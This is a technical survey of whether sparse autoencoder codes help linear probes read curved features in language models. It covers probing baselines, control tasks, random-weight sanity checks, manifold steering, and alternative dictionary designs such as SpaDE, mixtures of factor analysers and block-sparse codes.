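|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE code | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Sparse coding with a learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight tasks and the raw activation on six. Its average lead over the raw activation is 0.17 percentage points in both models. For Pythia, with 1,000 test texts per task, that is about 14 texts out of 8,000. The SAE trails the raw activation on Gemma by a larger margin, and its probe makes about 23% more errors than the probe on the activation. For Pythia, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained the SAE and the sparse-coding dictionary on activations from 50,000 tokens, a tiny amount by current standards, so the Pythia results do not show what a well-trained SAE can do.

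None of the eight tasks withholds combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark does this for natural text. The language model results therefore cannot confirm the advantage that sparse coding had on artificial data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest that SAE probes generalise badly in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests because of how SAEs learn, and that sparse coding itself is sound. The "living room" atom fits this account fairly well, because it had learned the English phrase rather than the concept, and a better encoder could not have fixed that.

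### Why ties are weak evidence against linearization

A linear probe on Gemma-2-2B's raw activations identifies the language of a parliamentary speech with 99.94% accuracy. No autoencoder code can noticeably improve on that, however it represents curved functions. The raw probe is at least 91.5% accurate on all eight tasks, and some of the remaining errors must come from ambiguous texts and wrong labels.

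The shape of the target matters as much as the score. Most of the labels in these studies ask whether something is present, or whether there is a lot of it, and a cutoff on one direction can answer both. Linearization would show up on other questions:

- whether a month falls in the first or third quarter of the year, which is periodic;
- whether a year lies between 1940 and 1950, which is an interval;
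- whether exactly one of two properties is present, which is an interaction.

None of the comparisons above was built around a target of this kind. Entailment comes closest, since it depends on how two sentences relate, but a language model may well have computed that relation by layer 20. Even when exact continuous quantities are available, researchers tend to turn them into labels with one-sided thresholds. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE trained on a model that reads light pulses from a detector in the Antarctic ice. The SAE explains 99.4% of the variance, so poor reconstruction is hardly a concern. The paper defines a "clean" event as one in which pulses with a certain flag make up less than 5% of the count and of the charge, and a bright event as one with a total charge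 of at least 160. A probe needs only to find a direction along which these quantities increase.

The way these studies select code entries also disadvantages local codes. Suppose an atom responds with weight 1 on one twenty-fourth of a circle, and only to positive examples, which make up half the data. Its class averages are 0.083 and 0, a difference of 0.083. An atom that responds with weight 1 to 60% of positive and 40% of negative examples has a difference of 0.2, so it ranks higher although it is much less reliable when active. With thousands of candidates, common but vaguely relevant atoms can displace the ones that tile a manifold. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge a similar bias towards entries with large values. This selection method does less harm when it keeps 1,024 entries than when it keeps 16.

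A nonlinear probe on the raw activation would show how much a linear probe could gain from using the code instead. If the nonlinear probe has enough training data but scores no better than a linear one, the activation probably contains little that a code could newly expose, and linear probes on the code and the activation should tie. If it scores much better, the next step is to measure how much of the difference a linear probe on the code recovers. Kantamneni and colleagues included three nonlinear methods among their baselines, but their main procedure keeps only the winning method for each task, so the comparison does not show the gap between linear and nonlinear probes. In all the conditions they tested, SAE probes scored lower on average than plain logistic regression. For typical text labels, then, any gain from the codes' nonlinear encoder is smaller than what the codes lose.

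### Activations that have already been bent

The ties may also arise because the network has already made the concept linearly readable. When a concept traces a curve through many dimensions, each coordinate is a function of the concept's value. A linear probe can combine many different functions of this kind, so an SAE has little left to add.

Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, make the connection between shape and readability exact. They study features whose value is a function, such as a belief spread over possible positions. Their method assigns a probe vector φ(p) to every point p of a manifold, so that an activation x gives the function φ(p)·x. They prove that the geometry of the vectors φ(p) determines which functions the model can represent linearly. If we swap the roles of probe and activation, the same result applies to an ordinary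 linear probe on activations that lie along a curve. Such a probe can read exactly the linear combinations of the curve's coordinates, of which a flat circle has only two.

Language itself may supply more. The theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts how strongly word vectors store each frequency of a cyclic concept. Let the position x run from −1 to 1 over one cycle, and suppose that the association between two words decays exponentially with their distance, at a rate set by a length σ. For many evenly spaced words, the wave that repeats n times per cycle then has amplitude

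aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + π²σ²n²)).

Under these assumptions, the flat circle is only the most visible part of the curve. The ratio of a₃ to a₁ is √((1 + π²σ²)/(1 + 9π²σ²)), so sin 3θ has its own coordinates, and their amplitude is always more than a third of the circle's.

Karkada and colleagues use the same idea to explain why linear probes can read dates and places. Position along a cycle, written as a number that climbs from −1 to 1 and then jumps back, is a nonlinear function of the coordinates on the circle, but it is also a sum of sine waves of every frequency. Without noise, a linear probe on the circle alone explains 61% of the variance in position, and a probe on the first six frequencies explains 91%. The unexplained share is roughly inversely proportional to the number of coordinates, and Karkada and colleagues found this relationship in word vectors trained on Wikipedia.

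These shapes are also robust. When Karkada and colleagues deleted all the statistics on how often two months occur together, 1,000-dimensional word vectors still arranged the months in a circle, and the similarities between months changed little. Other words that depend on the season, such as "ski" and "beach", carry enough information to restore the pattern. The paper's proofs cover word vectors and not language models, although the predicted shapes match those in several larger models.

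The argument is simpler for concepts with only a few values. If the average activations for the seven weekdays span six dimensions around their common mean, a linear probe with a constant term can assign any seven numbers to them, so it can match any function of the weekday on those averages. Seven averages will almost always meet this condition when activations have thousands of dimensions, though they may differ too little along some of the six dimensions for a probe to use them.

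An SAE could still help a linear probe read signals that the model stores faintly. Suppose the circle has radius 1, the wave sin 3θ has amplitude ⅓, and the rest of the activation adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 along every direction. A linear probe reads sin θ with an R² of 0.93 but sin 3θ with only 0.58. The best nonlinear function of the two noisy circle coordinates reads sin 3θ with an R² of about 0.69, even though it ignores the coordinate that stores the wave directly. A good local code of the circle could achieve much of that improvement. The bending of the curve therefore reduces the possible gain but doesn't eliminate it, and the gain should be largest for high frequencies, which the model stores most weakly.

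Experiments on raw activations support the idea of bent curves, but some are weaker tests of it than they seem. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied how a language model represents a normal distribution. It trained linear probes at every layer to identify the mean from nine values between 300 and 700, and found that together they represent the curve very well. Picking out a middle value resembles an interval target, but if the answer is whichever probe gives the highest score, the probes can succeed even when the activations lie on a straight line. For a position t on that line, the nearest of several values tᵢ is the one with the largest 2t·tᵢ − tᵢ². Each of these scores is linear in t, and the nonlinearity comes from choosing the largest. A single linear probe whose output must peak at 500 is a stricter test, because it works only if the activations bend. Such a probe would probably work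 on the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has six dimensions.

A model may also make features linearly readable because its own parts read them linearly. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, point out that attention heads move information between positions through linear maps, and that the output layer computes its scores for the next word in the same way. They prove that any feature the model decodes through such a map must lie in a linear subspace that is the same in every context. If the map computes w·h from the activation h, then activations from two contexts that need the same output can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. But the theorem covers only features defined as linearly decodable, so it mostly spells out that assumption. It does not apply to information that only a nonlinear layer uses.

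In a more informative experiment, Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear network. That network reached about 95% accuracy on new examples, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some training runs the model still arranged the numbers in circular patterns, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs and no others. This is one artificial task, but it shows that a network can hold an answer in a form that a linear probe mostly misses when nothing that uses the answer later has to read it linearly. In an ordinary language model, such answers are most likely to exist in the middle layers, before a nonlinear layer has computed the result and written it back for later layers to read. An SAE trained there would have something to linearize, whereas predicting text labels at a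 layer chosen because linear probes work best on it is close to the least favourable test for an SAE.

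## What does a linearly readable feature show about the model?

A linear probe on an SAE's code may recover a curved function that no linear probe can recover from the activation. This is weak evidence that the model represents or uses that function, because the linearization lemma covers every smooth function at once.

For example, a linear probe on the twelve-anchor code of a circle reads sin 3θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ and every other mixture of waves with up to three cycles per turn, with an R² of at least 0.98. Nobody chose the anchors to make these functions readable, and a model that stores the circle may use none of them.

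In the extreme case, the dictionary has one atom for every data point, and each point's code contains a single 1, so the code is a lookup table. A linear probe can give each atom any weight, so it can fit every possible labelling of the data, including labels assigned by coin toss. For example, if a code has one atom for each day of the week, a probe can read whether a day falls on the weekend, but also whether its English name contains the letter n (Monday, Wednesday and Sunday). There are 128 ways to label the seven days yes or no, and the probe can read all of them perfectly.

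Withholding a day from training would reveal the problem, but testing the probe on new sentences would not, because they mention the same seven days. If no training sentence mentions Sunday, the training data does not determine the Sunday atom's weight, so the probe cannot recognise Sunday as a weekend day. If the model stores a direction that Saturday and Sunday share, a probe on the raw activation may learn it from Saturday and extend it to Sunday.

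A high score on the code shows that the activation distinguishes inputs with different labels, because the SAE computes the code from the activation alone. That can be a discovery if the model might have discarded the information. But the nonlinear step that made the function linearly readable happened in the SAE, which is not part of the model.

### Random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the representations in ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes to predict randomly assigned parts of speech, with each word in the vocabulary keeping the same one wherever it occurred. To learn these random tags, a probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is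 its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe's 97.3% is poor evidence that ELMo represents grammar, because the same probe learns arbitrary tags almost as well. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was 31.4, so it probably relied less on recognising individual words.

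These results matter for SAEs because a linear probe on an SAE's code is in effect a network with one hidden layer. If many atoms each respond to a single word, the probe should easily learn labels assigned to words at random. People often trust linear probes because these probes can compute so little, but that reason is weaker when the input is a sparse code.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task because its random labels do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but there it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe, because that accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. This fits the lookup-table argument, since a probe can learn a random label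 for each word only if different words have distinguishable activations.

Other controls shuffle labels between inputs. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity reached at least 99.97% accuracy, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% baseline. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success from a model's internal state. These probes could do well just by detecting how far into the text the state occurs, so the control probes used labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the control probes' by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

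Shuffling does not address the argument from generality, however, because shuffled labels no longer depend on the input, so even a perfect lookup table would fail on new inputs. For a continuous concept, a better control would be a random function about as smooth as the target. Suppose a model stores cos θ, sin θ, cos 3θ and sin 3θ, but no wave with two cycles per turn. A linear probe on the activation reads sin 3θ with an R² of 1 and sin 2θ with an R² of 0, which is evidence that the model treats the two differently. A probe on a twelve-atom local code reads both almost perfectly, so its results would not show this difference.

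### Random networks and random atoms

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares TopK SAEs trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to SAEs trained on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described each sampled atom from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict which words activated the atom. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. They fell to near chance when every occurrence of a word received a new random vector, so that the model's input no longer showed which words were repeated.

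A likely explanation is that a random network still gives similar inputs similar activations, so an SAE can find atoms for particular words in it. But atoms from random models tended to respond to only one word or a few, such as "trainers" or "papers", while those from trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers. Heap and colleagues claim that average description scores are not enough to show that SAEs find anything of interest in trained models, but not that SAEs find nothing of interest there.

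In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. One version fixed all the atoms at random directions, and another fixed the encoder's directions. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the atoms move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. The paper reports an average description score of 0.87 for these baselines, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. When classifying texts with a single atom, the baselines reached an accuracy of 0.69 and the fully trained SAEs 0.72.

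Much of this near-parity comes from the soft-frozen SAEs, which are less random than their name suggests. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction r is nearly perpendicular to any given feature direction t. The vector 0.8r + 0.6t stays within the limit and has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to t, so a soft-frozen atom can learn a good deal about a feature. The fully frozen versions are stricter controls, and their reconstructions were much worse. With JumpReLU, they explained 58% and 60% of the variance, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen version and 85% for the fully trained SAE.

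With 225 active atoms per input, the best single atom for a concept classified texts with 70% accuracy whether the atoms' directions were trained or random. A trained encoder can apparently achieve much of this accuracy even with random directions, as it can with the random dictionaries of classical sparse coding. With 73,728 atoms to choose from, some will also match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

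Their experiment on artificial data is harder to dismiss, because the true directions were known. Each vector had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 directions, some of which appeared far more often than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered only 7–9%, mostly those that appeared most often.

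Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a good reply to the random-network result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations with different random starting weights. About 52% of the atoms were stable, meaning that a similar atom appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share collapsed, although the atoms' descriptions could still score highly. Training the model therefore creates structure that SAEs find repeatedly, even if description scores don't reflect it.

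### Steering along a curve

Finding the same structure repeatedly does not show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activation and measure the effect on the output, but these experiments also need controls. In one test, Korznikov and colleagues replace some of the code weights for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model's output then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. BatchTopK SAEs with random atoms scored 0.57 to 0.62 on tests of this kind, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for trained ones. A large enough set of atoms can produce almost any change to an activation, so a successful edit does not show that the model computes with those particular atoms.

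Deleting a direction can also mislead. If a model stores the same property along two directions, deleting one may leave its behaviour unchanged, and a newly fitted probe will still find the property. *Refit the Probe* warns in its subtitle that single-direction ablation is not a test of necessity.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for curved features in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer. They fitted a smooth curve through the averages, then replaced the activation with points along the curve from one answer to another. For comparison, they also used points along the straight line between the two answers.

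The model's answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but probability often jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how unnatural the outputs were by fitting a second curve through the model's ordinary answer probabilities and adding up how far each path deviated from it.

| Concept | Deviation along the curve | Deviation along the straight line |
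|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also ran the experiment in reverse, searching for activations that would make the output follow its natural path. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the corresponding values were 0.47 and 0.24.

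This is causal evidence that the shape of the curve matters, which no probe can provide. However, layer 28 is near the end of a 32-layer model, and the curve runs through averages grouped by the answer the model is about to give. A close link with the output is therefore less surprising than it would be for a concept in the middle layers that the model has yet to use.

Straight lines fail because they leave the circle. On a circle of seven evenly spaced days, the midpoint between two days that are three steps apart lies only 0.22 radii from the centre, where no day is much closer than the others. Changing the weight on a single local atom can also move the activation off the circle. If twelve atoms are spaced around a circle, a point halfway between two neighbouring atoms has a weight of about ½ on each, and deleting one weight leaves a point half a radius from the centre. Raising the weight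 on an atom that already matches the activation pushes the activation straight outwards. Moving along the circle requires lowering one atom's weight while raising its neighbour's.

Changing one atom may still have a meaningful effect, since distance from the centre seems to encode the strength of the feature. But someone who turns up a "Tuesday" atom to change the day may instead strengthen the model's representation of Tuesday.

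### Labels and counts

The same problem affects how people interpret atoms. The label "Cold weather and its effects" covers only one stretch of the temperature curve. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* gives the example of a curve of words that rhyme, more or less closely, with "-ore". The 23 atoms that reconstruct it have labels such as words beginning with "Hor", words beginning with "Port", the word "correlation", and descriptions of triangles. Several labels suggest the shared sound, but none mentions rhyme, so someone searching the labels for "rhyme" would miss the concept even though the atoms together represent it.

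For the same reason, we can't count concepts by counting atoms. Twenty-four atoms on one circle represent a single concept, and an atom in a small dictionary can cover several. The atoms an SAE learns also depend on the training run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted an atom as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to those of the same atom in the other SAE. The pairs shared 30% of their atoms in SAEs with 131,000 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42% in SAEs with about 33,000 atoms trained on Pythia-160M. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's atoms appeared in none of the others.

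Many of the atoms without a match in another run had good descriptions, so a clear label does not show that another run would find the same atom. Paulo and Belrose suggest that different runs may linearize a nonlinear feature in different ways. If two SAEs each place the same number of evenly spaced atoms around a circle, and that number is at least four, every atom is within 45 degrees of an atom in the other SAE. These atoms would match, because the cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of 45.6 degrees. To explain the mismatches, the suggestion would therefore require coarser coverage, uneven tilings or manifolds with more dimensions.

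In a related result, Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 10% of the atoms in their main SAEs were unstable, meaning that each had a match in at most 5% of other runs. The unstable atoms from different runs occupied much the same subspace, whose effective dimension was about 60% of the activation's. In artificial data with 20 directions crowded into one plane, SAEs recovered the shared plane better than the individual directions. This shows that a shared subspace can produce instability, but not that curved concepts cause it in GPT-2.

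The instability also matters less than one might expect from the counts. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed unstable atoms, the reconstruction and the model's predictions barely changed, even when they removed four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones. Descriptions of unstable atoms often mentioned fragments of words, while stable atoms more often stood for phrases and broader meanings. Stability also depended heavily on the type of SAE. With ReLU and a sparsity penalty, 81% of atoms were stable and only 0.3% unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

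### Discrete concepts and practical detection

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that single atoms are often the right units. They assume that a model builds each vector from at most K directions in a fixed dictionary, and that the concepts occur in enough different combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that no smaller dictionary can describe the same vectors exactly unless it sometimes uses at least twice as many directions at once. They also prove that, under further conditions, larger SAEs recover more of the true directions, starting with the most common.

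They tested the theory on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms. About 70% of the atoms in the 4,096-atom SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their atoms, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. For word prefixes, places and species, the best atoms matched both broad and narrow categories most accurately at the two largest sizes, so larger SAEs did not simply replace broad concepts with narrow ones.

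These results are strong evidence for reproducible atoms, but the theory leaves out the curved features where single atoms are most misleading. It assumes that no combination of up to 2K atoms nearly cancels out. Any three atoms in the same plane can cancel exactly with suitable positive and negative weights, so if K is at least 2, the theory excludes every tiling of a flat circle. Peng and colleagues therefore make a good case for discrete concepts that have their own directions, such as a particular musician or species, but a much weaker one for dates and temperatures.

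A practical detector needs only an atom, or a probe on several atoms, that responds to the right texts, so building one doesn't require knowing the model's true units. Dictionary size can matter. In one SAE with 4,096 atoms, a single atom responds to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest SAE has separate atoms for them. Labelled examples from the intended use can show whether an atom is specific enough, and whether it still works in another language, where the "living room" atom failed.

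## How can locality be measured in a dictionary or built into one?

A researcher can estimate both terms of the linearization lemma's bound for one concept in an existing SAE, then check whether linear probes on the code do as well as the estimate predicts. This test is a proposal derived from the theorem. Several of the studies discussed so far have done parts of it, but none has done all of it.

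### Finding the atoms and measuring their distances

The concept needs many known values, ideally arranged in a loop. Colour is a better choice than weekdays, because cos 4θ equals cos 3θ at seven evenly spaced points, so seven days are too few to distinguish fast waves from slow ones. Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B about 900 colour codes in a fixed sentence and found that hue runs around a circle in its activations. A researcher could vary the hue while holding lightness and saturation fixed, then average the activations for each hue to get a closed curve. The angle θ should measure distance along this curve, scaled to 360 degrees per turn, because the hues may be unevenly spaced along it.

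The next step is to find the atoms that rebuild the curve. When the values are known, the researcher can use the greedy search described earlier, which adds one atom at a time; otherwise, the researcher can group atoms by co-activation. With tens of thousands of atoms to choose from, some will fit by chance, so the researcher should choose the group on one set of prompts and measure it on another.

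The first measurement is the reconstruction error r, which is the distance between a point on the manifold and the group's reconstruction of that point, divided by the radius of the circle. It is worth measuring on single activations as well as on averages.

The second is locality. For each atom j in the group, let θⱼ be the hue at which its average response peaks, and let pⱼ be its share of the group's total weight on a given input. Then

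L = Σ pⱼ (θ − θⱼ)²

is the weighted mean squared distance, in radians and the shorter way round, from the input to the peaks of the active atoms. With 24 ideal anchors, the square root of its average over the circle is about 6 degrees. Many overlapping atoms that each respond over half the circle, with a cosine-shaped response, score about 39 degrees, and atoms that respond regardless of hue score about 104. An atom with several separate peaks has no single position, so the researcher should report it separately. The group's total weight also matters, because the lemma needs it to stay constant around the circle, apart from a fixed scale.

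These numbers give a prediction. Inside a disc of radius 1, one can extend cos kθ to a function whose slope is at most k and whose second derivative is at most k(k − 1). If we treat each atom as a point on the circle at its peak, the lemma bounds the error by about

k r + ½ k(k − 1) L.

Halfway between two of 24 anchors, r is 0.0086 and L is 0.017, so the bound for k = 6 is 0.31. The actual worst error is 0.29, so the bound is fairly tight for a good code.

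### Probing waves of rising frequency

The researcher then fits linear probes to predict cos kθ and sin kθ for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Separate probes take as input the raw activation, the SAE code, and the output of a random encoder with as many units as the SAE, each active about as often as an SAE unit. A nonlinear probe on the raw activation, such as kernel regression, estimates the highest accuracy a probe could reach.

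| Cycles per turn (k) | Worst error, interpolation between 24 anchors | R² after refitting the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | above 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.076 | 0.999 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.49 on average |

The errors equal 1 − cos(7.5k°). They allow for the wave's peak falling midway between two anchors, so the value for k = 3 is slightly above the 0.070 found earlier for sin 3θ. At k = 12, a refitted probe reads the wave almost perfectly if the wave's peaks fall on the anchors, but not at all if its zeros fall there. Fitting both the sine and the cosine and averaging their R² prevents a lucky alignment from inflating the score.

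With N evenly spaced anchors, the average R² falls to about one half at frequency k = N/2. Doubling the frequency at which a code's average R² reaches one half therefore gives its effective number of anchors, which can be compared with the number of atoms in the group. If a code has 60 atoms but its average R² falls to one half at k = 6, it resolves the circle no more finely than 12 ideal anchors would.

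The researcher should also withhold stretches of the circle from training, as with the withheld weekday. If the gap is 15 degrees wide, every atom of an ideal 24-anchor code still responds to at least half of its usual hues during training. If the gap is 45 degrees wide and starts at an anchor, two atoms never respond during training. Ridge regression leaves their weights at zero, so the probe fails in the gap even though the code is perfectly local. A probe on the raw activation may still succeed there. Comparing short and long gaps therefore shows whether a probe interpolates between values it has seen or has found a direction that works across the whole circle.

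| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The raw activation matches the nonlinear probe at every k | The model has already bent the curve enough, so the code has nothing to linearize |
| The code beats the raw activation and the random encoder at high k, and L is small | The learned atoms tile the manifold, and the theorem explains the gain |
| The code and the random encoder do equally well | The nonlinear encoding helps, but the learned atoms add nothing |
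| The code does well although L is large | Wide units produce the gain, so locality does not explain it |
| The code adds waves with even k but none with odd k | The units respond on half the circle, like opposite pairs of atoms |
| The code does worse than the raw activation at k = 1 | The reconstruction has lost part of the circle |
| Every probe fails, including the nonlinear one | The activation does not hold the value precisely enough |

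The ceiling in the last row can be low. If noise in the angle has a standard deviation of σ radians, the best possible R² for cos kθ is about exp(−k²σ²). With σ = 0.1, or about 6 degrees, the ceiling is 0.91 at k = 3 but only 0.24 at k = 12. Without comparing a dictionary's R² to this ceiling, one might attribute a limit of the model to the dictionary.

The researcher should run each experiment twice, first with one fixed sentence, where any gain comes mostly from linearization, and then with many different sentences, where the encoder also has to separate hue from everything else. The designs below differ mainly in how they would perform in these two conditions.

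### Encoding by distance to prototypes

In *K-Deep Simplex*, Tasissa, Tankala and colleagues start from the same idea as local coordinate coding. They learn a set of landmarks and compute each code under the sum-to-one rule and distance penalty for which Mueller and colleagues proved the Delaunay result. Training alternates between computing the codes and moving the landmarks. To turn the method into an autoencoder, Tasissa and colleagues use algorithm unrolling, in which each encoder layer performs one step of the iterative solver. Encoding therefore takes several steps, whereas an SAE takes one.

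Hindupur and colleagues built a one-step version called SpaDE, short for sparsemax distance encoder. This is the distance-based encoder that isolated the inner clusters in their earlier experiment. It gives prototype wᵢ the weight

zᵢ = max(0, −λ‖x − wᵢ‖² − τ),

where λ is a scaling parameter and τ takes whatever value makes the weights sum to one. Only prototypes close enough to x receive any weight, and their number can vary from input to input. Training uses the K-Deep Simplex penalty, which pulls active prototypes towards the data.

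The code is piecewise linear even though the formula contains a squared distance. The term ‖x‖² is the same for every prototype, so τ absorbs it, and the rest is linear in x as long as the same prototypes are active. When the prototypes are evenly spaced on a circle, setting λ to the inverse of the squared distance between neighbours reproduces the two-neighbour code exactly. SpaDE can therefore compute the theorem's local codes in a single step. Increasing λ concentrates the weight on fewer prototypes, with more of it on the nearest one.

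SpaDE did well where each input belonged to one cluster. In the experiment with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, the number of active units tracked each cluster's dimension almost exactly under one setting. Hindupur and colleagues also trained SAEs with 200 units on activations of DINOv2, an image model, for photographs from ten classes. SpaDE's best units matched the classes better than those of the other SAEs, and some matched a class perfectly. But Hindupur and colleagues chose mutually exclusive concepts for these experiments, and they acknowledge that SpaDE assumes concepts are separated by distance. They also warn that too much sparsity can produce units for special cases.

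Language models are harder for SpaDE. In Bhalla and colleagues' comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, it explained only about 62% of the variance, far less than the ordinary SAEs. This is probably because the activations are sums of many concepts, so the prototypes, like the joint landmarks discussed earlier, have to cover every combination. Giving each concept its own prototypes would not solve the problem, because all the weights together must still sum to one. A given hue would get a total weight of about ½ if one other concept of equal strength were present and about ¼ if there were three, and a linear decoder cannot have the right scale for both cases.

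### Fitting flat patches

A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) divides activation space into regions and fits a flat patch in each. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied this classical statistical method to language models. If an activation comes from region k, the model describes it as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise.

Here μₖ is the region's centre, the columns of Wₖ are a few directions along which activations vary near that centre, and z gives the position along them. The method computes the probability Rₖ(x) that an activation x came from region k, and these probabilities sum to one across regions. For each region, the code contains Rₖ(x) and the product of Rₖ(x) and the estimated position z within that region.

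This is close to the extended code that local coordinate coding uses with tangents. A linear probe on it can assign each region both a value and a slope. If a circle is divided into 24 equal regions and each point is clearly assigned to one of them, the best such probe has a maximum error of about 0.04 on cos 3θ. That is half the error of interpolating between 24 anchors, but the code has twice as many entries.

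Shafran and colleagues trained twelve MFAs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on 100 million activations. The MFAs had roughly 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions in each region. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", and others covered a broad theme such as film genres. Related regions tended to be neighbours. For 61% of the regions they examined, at least one of the three nearest regions had the same theme, and for 20% all three did. One group of neighbouring regions covered different emotions. MFAs therefore also spread a broad concept over several local regions, and a researcher still has to find the regions that belong together.

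The slopes can carry information that the regions lack. Shafran and colleagues tested whether editing part of the code changes the model's answer as intended, using either the full code or the region centres alone. On Gemma-2-2B, the centres were enough to change the continent, country or language associated with a city. But for the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the slopes. The full MFA beat SAEs on all of these tasks in both models, although a supervised method was much better on the multiple-choice task.

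Shafran and colleagues also report that interpretable parts make up 96% of an MFA's decomposition and 29% of an SAE's, weighted by the length of each part. This comparison favours MFAs because they divide an activation into two parts, a centre and an offset, while an SAE uses many. An annotator who recognises the general theme of a text has already interpreted much of the MFA's decomposition.

One drawback of an MFA is its size. With 32,000 regions, the centres and directions for Llama-3.1-8B contain about 1.4 billion numbers, roughly five times as many as an ordinary SAE with 32,768 atoms. The larger problem is reconstruction, since an MFA explained only about 55% of the variance in Bhalla and colleagues' comparison, less than SpaDE. The probabilities Rₖ(x) also express uncertainty about which single region produced an activation, so they cannot represent two concepts as both fully present.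 Two probabilities of ½ mean that the activation came from one region or the other.

### Giving each manifold a block of directions

Block-sparse featurizers address sums of concepts directly. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) divides the code into blocks, each with its own small group of directions. In the basic version, a linear encoder computes all the entries, and the featurizer keeps the k blocks whose vectors of entries are longest. It keeps every entry in those blocks, positive or negative. The length of a block's vector shows how strongly the concept is present, and its direction shows where on the manifold the input lies.

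The design follows from a simple statistical model in which each concept is usually absent and, when present, is equally likely to be anywhere in a small ball within its own subspace. With Gaussian noise, the most probable code minimises squared error plus a fixed penalty for every active block. Changing the position within an active block adds no penalty. An ordinary SAE penalises a second active atom equally whether it belongs to the same manifold as the first or to another.

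Fel and colleagues tested three versions on artificial sums of known manifolds. The best-matching block recovered each manifold's contribution with an average R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with 0.53 for an SAE and 0.38 for an MFA. When they let the MFA add its subspaces instead of averaging them by probability, its score rose to 0.88. The MFA therefore did poorly on this task mostly because it treated a sum as a choice between regions.

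Grouping atoms into blocks also shortens the description. Specifying which 64 of 32,768 atoms are active takes about 664 bits, but if the atoms come in blocks of four, specifying 16 of 8,192 blocks takes only about 164. Both codes also need bits for the 64 weights. On DINOv3, a newer image model, Fel and colleagues found the shortest total description with two to four dimensions per block. Even blocks with 16 dimensions available effectively used only two to four on average.

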